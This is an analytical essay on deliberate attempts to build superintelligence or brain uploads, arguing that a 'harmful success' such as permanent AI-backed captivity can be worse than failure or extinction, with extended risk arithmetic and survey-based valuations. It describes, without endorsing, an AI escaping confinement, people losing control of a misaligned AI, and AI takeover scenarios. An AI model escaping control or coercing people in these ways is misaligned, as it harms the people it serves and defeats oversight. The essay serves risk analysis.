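# Building a Singularity on Purpose: How a Successful Project Could Turn Out Worse Than a Failed One

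## What a deliberate singularity is, and what success and failure mean

A technological singularity is a period of very fast change that begins when minds smarter than humans exist and can improve themselves or their successors. It is a contested forecast, but some people and organisations try to bring it about on purpose. Most of them aim to build superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A smaller number aim at uploading, which is making a working software copy of a particular brain. The copy is called an emulation or an upload.

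A project of either kind can fail by producing nothing, and a superintelligence project can also end by killing everyone. A project that works can still coerce or harm the people its makers hoped to serve. Since at least 1993, writers on the subject have suggested that such an outcome could be worse than failure, and perhaps worse than human extinction.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

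The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have since disputed that, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) records. The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the one before, and if the gains shrink quickly enough, progress would level off.

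Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote him without this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the quotation just before it, but includes his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Together, the condition and the claim make Good's position look precarious, because humanity needs the machine soon and needs it to be docile.

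Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that such a machine would be docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he used "singularity" for the point at which superhuman minds start to drive progress and our existing models of the world stop working. He reasoned from the evolutionary past that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and that greater minds would bring a comparable speedup. Such minds might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

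Vinge thought Good's machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits. Its makers might confine it, but if it thought a million times faster than they did, it would have years of its own time to work out an escape. They might also build rules into it, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour.

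Vinge listed human extinction as a possible outcome, but wrote that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility". He asked readers to think of the different ways humans relate to animals, though he granted that some of the cruder physical abuses are implausible. In his examples, a world of superhuman minds still uses minds of roughly human ability as controllers inside machines or as components in the lower functions of a larger mind. Some of these might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication to their task that we would now treat as mental illness. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we call human.

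Vinge offered this as an analogy. He was pointing to a kind of future in which something like humanity survives, but in a condition few people would choose. A plain choice between survival and extinction leaves out that possibility. He did not claim that these minds would suffer or that their existence would be worse than no one existing at all. He also recalled Good's rule, to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, and admitted that it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

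### From predicting a singularity to causing one

Good and Vinge were mostly forecasting. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) explicitly turns the forecast into a programme. *Singularitarianism*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, says that Mark Plus coined the term "Singularitarian" and Yudkowsky then narrowed it. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense must act to make a singularity more likely, not just believe that one is coming.

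He wanted it fast, for reasons people still give. He argued that somebody will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. He also argued against delay because 150,000 people die every day, and because the coercion needed to enforce a delay would push the work into secret programmes, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

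Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth for every human being, and feared superintelligences that have no particular fondness for humanity and break people up for their atoms. He thought that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate us, creating it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He gave much less attention to the outcomes in between. He mentioned the idea that the first group to develop the technology would rule everyone else, but was confident that it was wrong because forces so large would affect all humans alike. If a small group can steer the technology, a singularity can arrive on schedule and leave most people under someone else's control.

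Several large companies now openly state this aim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that OpenAI is a superintelligence research company before anything else. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's plan to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Mustafa Suleyman announced a Microsoft team in November 2025 that would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays under control and works for people. Brain emulation has smaller backers, such as the non-profit Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research towards it.

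### Three senses of success

"Gentle", "personal" and "humanist" all promise something beyond a working machine. It helps to pull the promises apart, because "success" can mean any of three things:

- The technology works: a superintelligence exists, or an upload runs.
- It does what its makers want.
- The result is good for people, including any people who now exist as software.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separates creating a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. Whether the mind does what its makers want is a third question, because what they want can differ from what is good for everyone else. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue, so a system aligned with its owner's goals could still be a disaster for the owner's neighbours.

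The philosopher Nick Bostrom described cases in which the three do not occur together. In one, from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), somebody gives a superintelligence a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into hardware to compute the answer, killing the person who asked. The technology works very well, but nobody wanted the result. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, and the resulting world reflects that group's peculiar values. The machine works correctly and does exactly what its makers want, but everyone else may be much worse off, depending on what those values are.

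An uploading project could also succeed technically and still turn out badly. Bostrom imagined that the first successful upload, a flawless copy of a brain, keeps its memories, skills and values, finds ways to make itself smarter, and gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can stop anyone from following. Makers with good intentions could also cause a bad outcome by giving a machine goals that are close to human values but wrong on one important point.

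Four kinds of outcome follow.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null failure | The project ends without superintelligence or a working upload, and the world goes on as before | Vinge's case of very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "wakes up" |
| Extinction outcome | The project produces superintelligence, which kills everyone | Bostrom's solar-system calculator |
| Harmful success | The technology works and people survive, or live on as copies, but somebody or something coerces, owns or alters them, or makes them suffer | Bostrom's intolerant world government, run by the owners of the first superintelligence |
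| Good outcome | The technology works and people are better off | Vinge's best case, in which humans become their own successors and those who stay unaltered receive benign treatment |

The good outcome comes from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his paper, but he had doubts even about this outcome. He thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and that a mind that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it once was.

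A null failure is a much smaller event than permanent technological arrest, which Bostrom listed among the existential disasters because humanity would then never reach what it might have become. When one project shuts down, others can try again, and people may be glad or sorry about that.

### Existential risk, s-risk and hyperexistential risk

People who worry about AI often use "doom" for every bad outcome in that table. The forum essay *varieties of doom* objects that the word covers some outcomes less bad than death and some that are worse. Three other terms are more precise, and each identifies bad futures by a different feature.

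Existential risk is the oldest of these terms. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term for risks that are global and terminal. Such a disaster would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so extinction is only one form it could take. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A similar regime that never ended would be an existential disaster. He called a future a "shriek" if it gets beyond the human stage but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and many harmful successes fit that description.

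An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, whether or not anybody survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) introduced the worry by pointing out that survival need not mean utopia, and that futures without humans could contain vastly different amounts of suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose, suffering that is a by-product of pursuing some large goal, and suffering that no agent causes. Vinge's signal-processing minds would be a by-product case if they existed in vast numbers and could suffer.

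Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last updated in 2017, uses his term "hyperexistential risk" for any artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad, human-like competence) whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, which stand for anything worthless. In 2000, Yudkowsky could imagine extinction as a shared goal. By 2017 he had identified a class of outcomes worse than extinction, though he considered it a much smaller target than ordinary extinction.

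The categories overlap without coinciding. ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, give four examples that help to sort them:

- A misaligned AI wipes out humanity and nothing else of note happens. This is an existential disaster and neither of the others.
- The AI keeps humans as pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering. This is an existential disaster and a harmful success, but it involves no astronomical suffering.
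- The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering. All three terms apply.
- The AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. All three terms apply again, yet it is no harmful success in the sense of the table, because no human survives even as a copy.

ignoranceprior and colleagues class s-risks as a kind of existential risk, and suggest that arguably all of them are hyperexistential too. That fits the examples above. It does not fit every case. Take a future with 10^35 happy inhabitants, and add 10^25 miserable ones. The suffering would dwarf anything in history, so the definition of an s-risk is met, but only about one inhabitant in ten billion is miserable and civilisation has hardly lost its potential. Whether such a future is worse than extinction depends on how much weight one gives to suffering against happiness, which is a question in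 ethics that no definition will settle.

Some harmful successes fall outside all three terms. An AI-backed dictatorship that collapses after twenty years would be one.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

The modest claim that a harmful success can be worse than a null failure is easy to confuse with the strong claim that it can be worse than extinction.

One convincing case is enough to establish the modest claim, and a permanent tyranny backed by superintelligence is plainly worse than a world in which the project ran out of money and life went on. An enthusiast may reply that null failure has victims too, the people who will die of old age while they wait. Bostrom noted a version of this point: if what we want from the future includes the people now alive, then even a smooth transition that comes eighty years late is a disaster. But that is a reason to prefer a good outcome to null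 failure, and most people living under the tyranny don't get a good outcome either. If the regime does extend their lives, they will spend the extra years under its rule.

The strong claim is disputed. Bostrom allowed that a world built to the preferences of a single egoistical upload could, at worst, be "worse than worthless", which at least concedes that an outcome can have negative value. People who think almost any continued existence is better than none will still resist the claim, as will those who hope that a terrible regime might one day fall. Others, who give priority to preventing suffering, find it close to obvious. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, measures that reduce one of these risks may increase another. A safeguard that keeps humanity alive under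 a hostile superintelligence prevents the worst outcome if that outcome is extinction, but may make the worst outcome possible if some forms of survival are worse.

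## How a harmful success is compared with extinction

Comparing a harmful success with extinction requires a common scale. An obvious candidate is life expectancy weighted by quality of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used this scale to ask whether people alive today should want superintelligence, and how soon. He found that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to get it. But his calculations leave out the possibility of a harmful success, and including it can change the answer a great deal.

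### The choice to launch

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. People who ran that risk every year and never aged would live about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

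(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. At a 90% risk of universal death, for example, the average comes to 140 years, still well above 40, although nine times out of ten nobody lives to enjoy any of them.

The result holds even if the gain in lifespan is much smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the same formula would still allow a risk of one in three. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he counts the people who die every day as part of the harm of not building superintelligence.

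He then lets the launch date vary. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is a few years at most. He favours moving quickly until a system could be launched, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and postpones the "impersonal" view, on which possible future generations count as well. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulation theory, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

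Bostrom's formula has a general version with quality weights for life before and after the launch, and he assumes that both weights are positive. He also uses the probability of doom to mean the probability of extinction. Together these assumptions mean that anyone who survives the launch adds to the total, whatever their life is like. Bostrom remarks that the tolerable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher than 97%, plausibly 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. That follows if survival is always a benefit, but it may not be.

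### Adding captivity

Critics of the paper soon objected that it compares only three outcomes: people live and die as they do now, AI gives everyone a long life, or AI kills everyone. In a fourth outcome, large numbers of people live on in servitude they cannot escape, which could be much worse than a quick death.

It seems hard to defend classing fates worse than death among the arcane considerations. People already suffer things they regard as worse than death, and a medicine that could rebuild an ageing body could also keep someone alive against their will. The surgery comparison supports this too, since patients deciding on an operation want to know the chance of waking up paralysed and in constant pain as well as the chance of dying on the table.

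Bostrom's formula needs only one more term to cover this case. The extension, and the figures worked out from it below, are new arithmetic and not his. Let y be the chance of captivity that lasts 1,400 years, and let −k be the quality of a year spent in it, where an ordinary good year counts as 1. If k is 1, a day of captivity cancels one good day, and if k is 10 it cancels ten. Launching now pays only if

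(1 − x − y) × 1,400 − k × y × 1,400 > 40

which simplifies to

x + (1 + k) × y < 0.971

So each percentage point of captivity risk counts as much as 1 + k points of extinction risk. If only some people end up captive, y can instead stand for the expected share of the population held captive.

The next table fixes the risk of extinction at 20% and gives the highest captivity risk at which launching is still worthwhile. Two columns discount future years at 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, so distant years count for less.

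| Badness of captivity (k) | Lasts 1,400 years | Lasts 40 years | Lasts 1,400 years, discounted | Lasts 40 years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 75% | 12% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 7% | 60% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 20% | 0.24% | 0.42% |

Without discounting, the limit depends heavily on how long the captivity would last. At k = 10, shortening it from 1,400 years to 40 raises the limit from 7% to 60%, because 40 terrible years weigh little against a good chance of 1,400 excellent ones.

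With discounting, duration matters far less because later centuries hardly count. This makes launching look less safe, since the later centuries of a wonderful life are discounted too, and the 40 years that people would have had anyway become relatively more valuable. Even with no risk of captivity, discounting lowers the highest tolerable risk of extinction from 97% to about 44%.

One fair objection to the table is that if superintelligence could make life ten times worse than nothing, it might also make life ten times better than it is now. If the quality of the good outcome is also raised to 10, the undiscounted limit for 1,400 years of captivity at k = 10 goes back up from 7% to about 40%. Bostrom finds that very large improvements in quality make little difference to his results, because the good outcome in his model already far outweighs everything else. They make a large difference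 once the model includes an outcome below zero, because the result then depends on how bad captivity is compared with how good success is. Nobody knows either figure.

Captivity also affects how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p and shrinks at a steady rate r as safety work proceeds. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a good one, the best time to launch is

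t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the extinction risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best delay of about eight months. Adding a 5% risk of captivity at k = 10, falling at the same rate, raises p from 0.2 to 0.75, because each percentage point of captivity risk counts eleven times. The best delay is then about 13 years. This assumes that safety work reduces both risks equally fast, but work that only makes an AI obey its owners might not.

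The possibility of an outcome worse than death also weakens one of Bostrom's arguments about fairness. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. That holds if death is the worst outcome, but everyone has more to lose if some outcomes are worse. If captivity would fall mainly on people without power, the poor might have the most to fear from an early launch.

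Captivity could be milder than this. Suppose an AI keeps people confined for 1,400 years at a tenth of the quality of an ordinary free life. On this scale, that is worth 140 good years, which is more than 40 years of freedom. Captivity for 1,400 years is worse than a null failure only if its quality is below 1/35 of an ordinary good life, or about 3%, and worse than extinction only if its quality is below zero. The modest claim and the strong claim are therefore almost the same on a scale of life-years. Many people will feel that this is wrong, because they would choose 40 free years over 1,400 years in captivity. If so, they value something besides the quantity and quality of life, and the scale leaves it out.

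### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a very different figure for the risk worth taking in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If the AI takes control and is aligned with human flourishing, the economy grows by 30% a year in their main example, compared with 1.75% without transformative AI. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, they find that the planner should go ahead only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

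Much of the distance between 97% and 0.28% comes from a single assumption about the value of being richer. The planner's satisfaction at consumption level C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling. At θ = 1.5, for instance, it can never exceed 2, however rich people become. At θ = 1, where the formula turns into a logarithm, there is no ceiling. Changing θ and nothing else in the main example gives these results:

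| θ | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

A planner who is indifferent at a risk of 0.28% must think that a world without transformative AI already has 99.7% of the value of the perfect one, so the possible gain justifies almost no risk. In Bostrom's model, the world without superintelligence has only 1/35 (about 3%) of the value of the good outcome, so almost any risk is worth taking. A launch in his model gives people more time alive, while in Growiec and Prettner's it raises consumption for a humanity that would otherwise carry on.

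Growiec and Prettner choose a θ above 1 because most estimates based on individuals' attitudes to risk are above 1, but they warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the survival of the species. They also accept that the gamble would be more attractive if AI reduced deaths from other causes. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26, compared with the 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner use for consumption. With a curvature that low, the value of a longer life has no upper limit.

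Although the two models disagree, no outcome in either is worth less than extinction. Growiec and Prettner require that consumption never falls below subsistence, which keeps satisfaction from going negative, and they assign death a value of zero. Their definition of AI doom includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and they mention the suffering of people who live in a dystopia under AI rule. But they treat such suffering as one of the side effects that raise the danger of extinction or permanent incapacity, and they never give it a value below that of extinction.

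The floor matters because, at θ = 1.5, satisfaction has an upper limit but would fall without limit if consumption could drop towards zero while people stayed alive. Consumption is a poor measure of suffering, so one shouldn't read much into the curve's exact shape. A simpler test uses the same weights as before but measures k against the quality of the perfect outcome. At k = 10, the planner could then accept a captivity risk of only about 0.025%, or one in 4,000, even with no risk of extinction.

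### What makes a life worse than death

All of these calculations assume a value for k. The nearest thing to a measurement of k comes from health economics. Researchers there score states of health on a scale where full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead are negative.

Many of them describe health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the worst state the original version can describe, a person is confined to bed, unable to wash, dress, or carry on usual activities, in extreme pain, and extremely anxious or depressed.

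Researchers then score a state with a method called the time trade-off. They might ask someone how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is six, the state scores 0.6.

Interviewers ask a different question if the person would rather die than live in the state. In the older procedure, they offer a choice between dying immediately and spending some time in the state followed by full health, for a total of ten years. Suppose that someone needs eight healthy years to make up for two years in the state. Each year in the state then cancels four healthy ones, so it is worth −4. In newer studies, interviewers describe ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and ask how many of the healthy years the person would give up to avoid the years in the state. A person who would give up all ten gives the state a score of −1.

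The worst state is −0.59 in the best-known British set of scores and about −0.29 in a later English set for a more detailed version of the questionnaire. In other countries' sets, the lowest scores are around −1. These scores correspond to a k between roughly 0.3 and 1. With a 20% risk of extinction and no discounting, a k of 1 allows a launch with a captivity risk of up to 39%.

But the limit of −1 comes from the survey methods and doesn't show how bad life can get. In the newer method, the interviewer has no more healthy years to offer, so can't record a lower answer. In the older one, with time divided into quarters of a year, answers could go as low as −39, and analysts rescaled them to stop at −1 so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the average. The surveys are good evidence that ordinary people consider some lives worse than death, but we can't use them to determine whether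 k might be 10 or 100.

Another reason for caution is that most of the people who answer the questionnaire are members of the public who have never been in the state they are asked to imagine, and people who are in it may judge it differently. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them tended to underestimate how unwilling the patients were to give up time. If captives adapted in a similar way, outsiders would overestimate k. But captivity might be worse than anything in the questionnaire, which doesn't cover deliberate cruelty or the knowledge that there is no way out.

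Duration is another difficulty. The surveys ask about periods of around ten years, and the usual scoring assumes that each year in a state is as bad as the last. But some people would accept a bad state for a few months and refuse it for a decade. Nobody has asked people about 1,400 years in such a state, and it isn't clear that anyone could give a meaningful answer.

### How the ranking depends on ethics

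People who agree on k could still disagree about the ranking, because ethical views differ on whose lives count and whether lives should be added up.

Bostrom's own calculation uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. On this view, each person loses about 40 years to extinction, and the generations who never come to exist lose nothing. Extinction is therefore less of a disaster than it is on many other views, which makes the strong claim easier to accept. In the undiscounted sums, 1,400 years of captivity at k = 1 is 35 times as far below zero as a null failure is above it.

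Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Extinction becomes far worse on this view because it destroys the whole future. Bostrom showed in earlier work, which he cites in the paper, that on the impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But a future that never happens still scores zero, so a future with more misery than happiness is worse than extinction. A world with a billion people in misery might still be better than extinction if enough others were flourishing, and some people will count that against the view. Growiec and Prettner raise the related problem that an AI that maximised total welfare might fill the world with as many people as possible, all with lives barely worth living.

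Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. A mild version gives suffering extra weight, which raises k in the formula. If someone counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, a k of 1 becomes a k of 10. On an absolute version, no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, so the strong claim is almost trivially true, since an extinct species doesn't suffer. This version also has an unwelcome consequence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), warns that the best plan for an AI whose goal is to minimise human suffering is to kill everyone as soon as it can, because humans will always find some way to suffer. People who give priority to preventing suffering can avoid this conclusion by adding a rule against killing, but their ranking then no longer depends on suffering alone.

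On a rights-based view, people have claims that others may not override, even to produce a better total. This explains the earlier reaction to the cage. Confining people for 1,400 years wrongs them even if it gives them more total welfare than they would otherwise have had, so a comfortable captivity can be worse than a null failure. The view gives less guidance on whether captivity is worse than extinction, because killing everyone violates their rights too. One approach is to let people judge for themselves. Some would prefer captivity and others death, and a captor who stops the second group from dying wrongs them again.

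Rights also bear on the decision to launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the life-year calculation assumes they want. He expects the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Many people, including him, also care about future generations, whom the calculation leaves out.

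Bostrom's paper suggests the reply that waiting isn't neutral either, since the people who will die of old age during a long delay may not have agreed to it. Someone who believes in rights will probably answer that failing to save people is different from exposing them to a new danger. That answer is a fairly strong objection to gambling with extinction, and the possibility of captivity makes it stronger. If the likely captives are a minority, a majority vote would risk other people's freedom, whereas voters who accept a risk of death that everyone shares are at least risking their own lives.

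In practice there may be no vote. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, and they suggest that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks. The decision could therefore depend on how these few people rank the outcomes, whether or not their ranking is correct.

### Ranking the failures instead of the outcomes

Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, approach the matter from another direction. They rank the ways in which a project could go wrong, as part of an argument that international law obliges states to regulate AI. They separate the problem of alignment from the problem of control, which is how people can keep command of a system more intelligent than they are. A project can solve both, either or neither, which gives four cases, listed here from best to worst:

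1. People control the AI, and it is aligned.
2. People lose control of the AI, but it is aligned and improves their lives.
3. People control the AI, but it is misaligned and sometimes acts against their interests.
4. People lose control of an AI that is misaligned.

Druzin and colleagues rank the last case as the worst because nobody could correct the mistake. That is a good reason, and it applies to captivity as much as to extinction, but the ranking does not separate them. If the strong claim is true, the worst case should be split in two, because an uncontrollable AI that kills everyone would be less bad than one that keeps people alive and makes them suffer without end.

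The order of the middle two cases is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues admit that an aligned AI beyond anyone's control would take away much of humanity's agency, but they still prefer it to a misaligned AI that people can correct. That ranking makes sense if welfare is what matters. Someone who cares more about self-government might well prefer the AI that people can correct, at least if they could survive its mistakes.

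The first case's ranking as the best is less secure than it looks, because the authors use "aligned" in two ways. They define the alignment problem in terms of intended goals, which may be those of developers, policymakers or other stakeholders, but their description of the best case supposes that the AI promotes human flourishing. An AI that served a dictator faithfully would fit the definition and so belong in the first case, though his subjects might rank it last.

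## Human values specified almost correctly

Writers on AI risk use the term "near miss" for an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that matters. Most goals an AI might have give it no reason to keep people alive, but an AI whose goals refer to people has a reason to keep them alive or create new ones, and it could treat them badly for as long as it exists. So trying to give an AI human values might make an outcome worse than extinction more likely.

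### The clustering argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, made this argument to a reader of the forum who had asked whether uploading might be riskier than AI. Nobody who builds an AI can be sure which design they will end up with. If they aim for a friendly AI, Dai reasoned, the possible results lie around that target. He also thought that the designs whose outcomes would be worse than extinction cluster near it. People who try to build a friendly AI may therefore be more likely to produce one of those designs than people who never considered friendliness.

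On a dartboard with paradise at the bullseye, a thin ring of hell around it, and extinction everywhere else, a player who aims at the bullseye will hit the ring more often than one who throws blindly. How much more often depends on the ring's width and the player's skill, and Dai's argument includes no estimate of either.

One participant wanted to see the claim about clustering developed further. Another suggested starting from a successful design and looking at the ways it could go wrong:

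- The goal could lack an essential value, include a false one, or combine the right values by the wrong recipe.
- The AI could have the right values and misapply them, for instance by misjudging which programs are conscious. It might build a civilisation of uploads who feel nothing, or make conscious people endure hardship for the sake of programs that feel nothing.
- The makers could get a starting condition wrong, such as how the AI chooses its goals or keeps them stable while it modifies itself. The error might only show up much later.

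The same participant conceded that neither mistake about consciousness is worse than extinction. A civilisation of unfeeling uploads would be extinction, with a convincing imitation left behind. The list shows that a design near the target can go wrong in many ways, but that is not enough to support Dai's argument.

Dai replied that the clustering was obvious and that he had little to add. But he thought an AI was more likely to lead to an outcome worse than extinction if it extracted its values from people automatically, or resembled an upload, than if programmers wrote its values by hand. Someone answered that this wasn't at all obvious.

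The best support for the clustering claim is probably that an outcome can be worse than extinction only if it contains minds that suffer, and few goals include creating minds. But an AI might also create such minds as a means to an unrelated goal, in which case some of the danger comes from goals far from human values.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, described two near misses in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering.

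In a scenario called SignFlip, an AI contains a function, V, that represents human values perfectly. V gives every possible future a score, with higher scores for futures that people would judge better. The makers tell the AI to maximise V, but a cosmic ray strikes its memory and turns V into −V. The AI now looks for the future with the lowest V score, which is by definition the worst one it could bring about.

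Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray, and independent teams could each write out the goal and compare versions to catch a stray minus sign. But people do make this kind of mistake. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or a string of random letters would have kept the hackers out.

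In the other case, MisconfiguredMinds, the makers ask the AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is, and the minds it builds suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the suffering to be far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

He also finds near misses in ordinary life. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, so hunters trap more animals to sell, sometimes ones that buyers have just set free. This trade exists only because some people care about animals.

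The two AI cases call for different precautions. In SignFlip, a more accurate account of human values makes the outcome worse. If campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too. Somebody who valued happiness and gave no weight to suffering would be safer in this case, because the reversed goal would only be to prevent happiness. But they would still want to fill the universe with happy minds, which would risk MisconfiguredMinds. Somebody who cared only about preventing suffering would not want to fill the universe with minds, but would be fully exposed to SignFlip.

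Tomasik uses a short calculation to show how small a chance of SignFlip could matter. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could possibly exist, a figure he picks purely for illustration. Let S be the greatest possible amount of suffering and p the chance of a flipped sign. At best, an AI that opposes suffering removes all of it when the sign is right. When the sign is wrong, it creates S. Giving the AI a concern for suffering therefore does more harm than good if

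p × S > S / 1,000,000

which holds whenever p is above one in a million.

The threshold is so low because the calculation counts only suffering, which leaves little to gain and a great deal to lose. Somebody who also values happiness will get a different answer. To extend the sum beyond Tomasik's version, let extinction be worth 0, the best outcome 1, and the flipped outcome −k. Building an AI that maximises V is then better than extinction if

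p < 1 / (1 + k)

The limit is 50% if k is 1 and about 9% if k is 10. It falls to one in a million only if the worst future is about a million times as bad as the best one is good.

Tomasik has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it is good for people to have, at least if they go on to study such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI.

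Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are worse than wide misses, such as an AI that only maximises paperclips. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough of our values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. For these reasons, Tomasik warns that his curve relating alignment research to near-miss risk leaves out other sources of suffering. He thinks that SignFlip, together with more realistic errors like it, could still be bad enough to settle the comparison even if it is very unlikely, but he isn't certain.

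### When the goal leaves something out

Engineers can check a goal for a sign error, but making sure it includes everything people care about is much harder because nobody has a complete list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when an incomplete goal does harm.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute k also has a minimum, b_k. People's utility U depends on all L attributes, but the AI's goal depends on only J < L of them.

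If the AI's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count towards its goal, so it wouldn't have settled. This can happen without any hostility towards the things that people value, as long as the AI has another use for the resources.

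Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may be harmless, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't:

1. For every level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
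2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

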